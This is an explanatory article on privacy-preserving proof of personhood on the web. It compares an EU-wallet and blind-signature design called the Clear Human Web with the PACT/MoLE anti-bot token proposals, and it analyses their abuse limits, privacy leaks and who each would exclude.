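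The state could give Ruth many copies of her PID, each with a different signature and key, and her wallet could use each copy once. The two sites would then have nothing to compare, but the state could still recognise every copy. A zero-knowledge proof would solve both problems by showing that her phone holds a valid PID without revealing it. Longfellow, a published system, can do this on a phone in under a second. But it discloses at least one item from the credential, and Porcelli found that the EU's reference wallet app doesn't turn it on.

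A wallet responds only to sites that identify themselves with a certificate. Under rules that apply from 24 December, sites must register to get one. This makes it harder for a scam site to collect identity data from its visitors. But a hobby forum would also have to register with the authorities just to check that its visitors were people, and dissidents who ran a site anonymously might have to tell the authorities who they were.

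### The age app as a model

The EU's age-verification app lets websites check a person's age without using the wallet. A person proves their age once to a dedicated provider, which sends a batch of digital certificates to their phone so that they can show a new one at each site. The site checks that the provider is on a list of trusted providers and doesn't have to register. In April 2026 the Commission urged member states to make the app available by the end of the year. Porcelli treats the app as a precedent for tokens that prove only that someone is a person.

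The age provider has seen every certificate it issued, so if a pornography site handed one back, the provider could look up whose phone received it. The preferred method in the app's specification is a zero-knowledge proof, which would hide the certificate. Porcelli uses an older technique, the blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a token without seeing it.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. All results are remainders after dividing by 33.

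- Ruth's browser picks a random number, 5, as her token, and another number, 2, to hide it. It sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
- The issuer signs by raising 7 to a secret power, which is also 7. The remainder is 28, and it sends that back.
- The browser divides by 2 and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5.
- Anyone can check the signature with the issuer's public power, 3, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5.

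The issuer has seen 7 and 28 but never 5 or 14, so it can't recognise the token when Ruth spends it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Someone who later broke the mathematics could forge new tokens but couldn't trace old ones, because almost any other token, combined with a different hiding number, could also have produced the 7. These tokens are therefore safer than the credentials whose old secrets could one day link a person's accounts.

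### A refill and a visit

Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes combining the wallet and the blind signature in a design called the Clear Human Web, last revised on 31 October 2026. It can't run until people have wallets and somebody registers as an issuer. A person first collects a stock of tokens, ideally well before they need them.

1. Ruth's browser asks the issuer for a refill.
2. The issuer asks her wallet for her PID without any details from it, and for a pseudonym that the wallet creates for this issuer.
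3. The issuer checks that the PID is genuine, current and not revoked. It records only the pseudonym and how many refills it has served to it.
4. The browser sends a fixed number of hidden random values. The issuer signs them, and the browser uncovers the signatures and stores the finished tokens.

Visiting a site then involves neither the wallet nor the issuer.

1. Ruth opens a news site. A program in front of the site, called the gate, replies with a list of issuers it accepts.
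2. Her browser repeats the request with one of her tokens attached.
3. The gate checks the token against the issuer's public key and makes sure nobody has used it there before.
4. The gate opens a session, and Ruth can read without spending another token until it ends. The site limits how fast she can load pages.

At the end of each period the issuer switches to a new key, and any unused tokens stop working. Site owners can get a similar token for their web address, which shows readers that a person vouches for the site, but not that a person wrote the articles or that they are honest.

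The news site receives confirmation that someone with a PID vouches for the visitor. That person may have sent a program to read the site, which Porcelli allows as long as the program uses the person's own tokens.

The design suits reading much better than posting. The forum couldn't recognise Ruth from one session to the next, so it couldn't ban her for publishing a colleague's address. It could only end her session, and she could use another token to return. Porcelli leaves comments and votes to a later version, in which each person has one pseudonym per site.

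### How many visitors one person can be

Porcelli gives a limit on how often one person can appear on a site:

N(p, s, e) ≤ Σ kᵢ

N is the maximum number of separate visitors that person *p* can appear to be on site *s* during period *e*, counting each new session as a visitor. It is the sum of the tokens kᵢ that each issuer *i* accepted by the site grants per period. If a site accepts one issuer that grants 5 tokens and another that grants 3, one person can appear to be at most 5 + 3 = 8 visitors. An attacker who wanted 10,000 sessions in one period would need 10,000/8 = 1,250 people.

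This holds only if both issuers are honest and Ruth uses one pseudonym with each. Today's wallet design doesn't enforce the second condition, because it lets people hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer and delete them. Ruth could collect 5 tokens, delete her pseudonym, and come back under a new one for 5 more. With four pseudonyms at the first issuer and two at the second, she would have 4 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 26 tokens. An attacker could get 10,000 tokens from the first issuer alone by showing a PID 2,000 times. At ten seconds per request, that would take about five and a half hours.

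The issuer could count PIDs instead of pseudonyms, but that would rely on the serial-number effect that the design is meant to remove, and it would stop working once wallets used a different copy of the PID each time. The better remedy is a pseudonym that a person can't replace. The Commission has discussed one as a defence against troll farms and still lists it as a requirement, but the current design doesn't support it. A person may also have several wallets, each with its own pseudonyms, and nothing yet connects those pseudonyms to the same PID.

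Even a perfectly enforced limit would only loosely restrict how many visitors one person could appear to be on a site, because the same tokens have to cover all of a person's browsing. With 8 tokens, Ruth could open only eight sessions across the web before the next period, unless her browser reused tokens and let sites link her visits. Porcelli therefore expects issuers to grant many more tokens than reading requires. But if an issuer granted 300 so that people could read freely, one person could also appear as 300 visitors to a single site.

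That would be useless for counting votes, but it could still slow down a program that copies whole sites. If a site allows ten pages a minute and hour-long sessions, a person with 8 tokens could load at most 8 × 10 × 60 = 4,800 pages.

### Who could still cheat or spy

Porcelli tests the design against seven kinds of adversary.

| Adversary | What they can still do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
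| A site that keeps everything it receives | Link visits by network address | Each token is a new random number |
| Several sites together | Compare network addresses | Tokens from different visits have nothing in common |
| A site working with an issuer | Compare the times of refills and visits, or let machines in | Early refills, and removing the issuer from the trusted list |
| The state | Find out who collects tokens, if it runs an issuer or gets its records; revoke a PID | It can't tell from the tokens what anyone reads |
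| A person who rents out tokens | Sell all the tokens they can get | The number of tokens per period |
| A program acting for a person | Use up that person's tokens | The same number, and the site's speed limit |
| Someone watching the network | See which addresses contact issuers and sites | Tor |

A dishonest site can also enter another site with a token that Ruth has just given it. She could prevent this by getting a token that works only at the site she is visiting, but she would have to contact the issuer at that moment, which would reveal to the issuer when she was browsing.

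Renting out credentials is especially safe for the seller here because the site can't trace a rented token to anyone. It therefore can't ban the seller, who loses only the token. Porcelli mentions two possible deterrents from other researchers. One reveals the owner of tokens used too many times in one place, and the other lets a buyer steal the seller's secret. Adding either to his design would require changes to the wallet.

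Who is let in also depends on who keeps the list of trusted issuers. If an issuer signs tokens for machines, those machines can enter every site that trusts the issuer until somebody removes it from the list. Porcelli hasn't settled whether the EU, each country or each site should keep the list.

### PACT and MoLE

Browser makers are trying to verify people without relying on state identity. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a proposed standard it is developing with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge, according to Bernama's *Cloudflare, Major Browsers To Develop Privacy-Preserving Web Verification Standard*. The aim is to spare people the puzzles and blocked pages they often encounter when using a VPN or a private browser window.

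*PACT*, a technical account by Firefox maker Mozilla, starts from the view that bots do harm by working faster than people can. A site that can limit how much each visitor does therefore doesn't need to know who they are, or even that each is a different person. The limit has to depend on something an attacker can't cheaply copy, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing.

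Suppose Ruth pays for a VPN. The VPN company acts as an "Anchor" and gives her browser a batch of tokens, called Endorsements. When she visits a shop, her browser swaps one for a Credential from the shop's "Moderator", which may be the shop itself or an outside company. The Moderator learns only that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for her, not which one.

The user's Credential contains a hidden balance. The Moderator can raise it if the user behaves well and lower it if they seem to be abusing the site, without seeing the balance or linking their visits. It can also cut the user off by refusing to return an updated Credential, which the first version of the Clear Human Web can't do. But if one Moderator serves many sites, losing the Credential affects the user on all of them. Mozilla answers that sites can already block someone across all of them by sharing an account system.

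The protocols behind PACT are called Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements, or MoLE. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, who work for Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, published a first draft, *MoLE Protocols*, in July 2026. A companion IETF draft, *draft-jms-mole-architecture*, aims to protect users even if the companies involved collude. This protection is still a goal, since Mozilla writes that the whole system needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

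Mozilla claims less for the tokens than Techzine's *Cloudflare and browsers launch PACT to against bot abuse*, which describes them as proof that a human is behind a request. A company that runs AI agents could set up its own Anchor and vouch for them, and each site would decide whether to accept that Anchor. A person with a phone, a VPN and two subscriptions could also get Endorsements from all four companies.

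Hiding the Anchor also creates a security problem. The Moderator can't give users with a costly subscription more initial access than users with a cheap phone number, because the difference would reveal which Anchor they had. Mozilla concludes that everyone has to start with the access appropriate for the weakest Anchor. If a site accepts both a $10 subscription and a British phone number, an attacker will choose the number, which costs about 10 cents to verify.

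Mozilla wants sites to pool encrypted reports so they can find out which Anchors let in the most abuse, without learning who used them. A site could then stop accepting a bad Anchor, but this would also shut out that Anchor's honest users. If cheap prepaid phones attract the most fraud, many of those users will be people who can't afford anything else. Mozilla also worries that sites will avoid risk by trusting only a few well-known Anchors, which would make those companies the gatekeepers of the web.

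### Who is shut out

The Clear Human Web excludes everyone without a PID, which includes most people outside the EU. About 450 million people live in the EU, so a site that accepted only tokens based on EU wallets would turn away more than nine-tenths of the world. Inside the EU, people without papers would have trouble getting a PID because a state must first establish who they are. Migrants who fear deportation may not ask for one.

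The wallet also needs a personal device, so people who share a phone with their family or have none may be unable to collect tokens even if they have a valid identity card.

Others could lose access later, if the state revokes their PID and their stored tokens expire. Even Porcelli's most private version requires a valid PID, so the state would still have this power.

People who do get in may still reveal information about themselves. If Ruth opens the forum from her hospital's network, the forum's operator sees an address that may belong to the hospital. The token also names its issuer, and if each country has its own, the operator learns which country she probably lives in. That hardly matters on a large German site, but on a small forum about corruption in Malta, a token from a Maltese issuer would narrow the visitor down to about half a million people, and the network address and posts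 could narrow that further.

PACT would exclude different people.

| | State ID, as in the Clear Human Web | Account, subscription or phone, as in PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Who has trouble getting in | People without a PID or a suitable phone | People without money, a phone number or a settled account |
| Who can take access away | The state | The company behind the account, or the site's Moderator |
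| What extra identities cost an attacker | Little today; a recruited person for each small batch if wallets limit pseudonyms | The price of another account or number |
| What the visitor reveals to the site | Possibly their country | Only that they have some accepted Anchor |

An exile whose government has cancelled her passport may still have a VPN subscription and a ten-year-old email account, so PACT could admit her when a system based on her state's ID would not. A pensioner with an identity card and few online accounts might find the wallet easier, if he has a phone that can run it. Someone who has just fled an abusive partner and abandoned her old accounts may have valid ID but little that an Anchor would accept.

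The two groups overlap most among the poor, and many people without ID also have trouble getting a phone number. A homeless person who loses a bag may lose their ID card, phone and access to their accounts at once.

A state has to follow its own law before it revokes a document, at least in countries whose courts can enforce this, while a company can close an account because of a software error. But a person who loses an account can usually find another company, and most people who lose a document can't get a replacement from another state.

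### Other ways in

Both designs could admit more people by accepting more kinds of proof. Porcelli reports that MoLE already includes a method for proving that somebody holds a valid digital document, so a PACT site could in principle accept state wallets as well as subscriptions. In his formula, the limit per person is the sum of the tokens each issuer grants, so if the site with issuers granting 5 and 3 added one that granted 2, the limit would rise from 8 to 10. The higher limit is a small drawback compared with the benefit of letting in people who can't use the first two issuers, as long as the new issuer can hold each person to 2.

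Issuing tokens in person helps people who have no suitable phone. A library or post office could check Ruth's identity card and give her tokens on a cheap plastic card, which she could use at a shared computer. This doesn't help people without ID, because libraries that didn't ask for it would need another way to stop people from collecting tokens at every branch, such as scanning faces or having all branches hand out tokens during the same hour.

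Vouching can work for people without papers. A refugee charity could issue tokens to people its staff know, and a site could accept, say, no more than 500 of them a month, so that an attacker who bribed the staff would get at most 500 sessions there in that time. But the site can apply that limit only if it can tell which tokens came from the charity, and then it also knows that the visitor is probably a refugee. PACT would protect the visitor by hiding the charity's name among the other Anchors, but then the site couldn't limit the charity separately. For somebody hiding from a government, the hidden name is probably worth more than the limit.

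Existing alternatives to the wallet are limited. Estonia's information-system authority (RIA) explains in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that the wallet is voluntary and that people can keep using an ID card or Mobile ID. These options help someone who dislikes the wallet app, but they also come from the state. The EU regulation forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use a wallet, but it is less clear whether this would protect a reader turned away by a site that accepts only tokens and never contacts a wallet itself.

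The most inclusive fallback is to let people in without proof and limit what they can do. PACT offers a version of this. A visitor without an Endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA, open an account or log in through another service. The system would treat them no worse than the web does today, although AI can now solve many CAPTCHAs.

Limits on unverified visitors work well for some activities and badly for others. A forum can let anyone read and count only verified members' votes, so that 10,000 fake accounts have no effect on its rankings. Posting is harder to limit. If every unverified account may write three comments a day, the owner of 10,000 accounts can write 30,000. If the forum instead accepts 300 unverified comments a day in total, the attacker can use up all 300 and crowd out the refugees or dissidents the forum meant to let in.

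Moderators could choose from the queue by reading the comments instead of taking the first 300. They could also let an account leave the queue after several useful posts, which would let Ruth earn trust under a pseudonym without a credential. AI can write useful posts too, so this wouldn't prove that she was a person. But an attacker would have to spend weeks contributing to the forum with each account before it could do damage.
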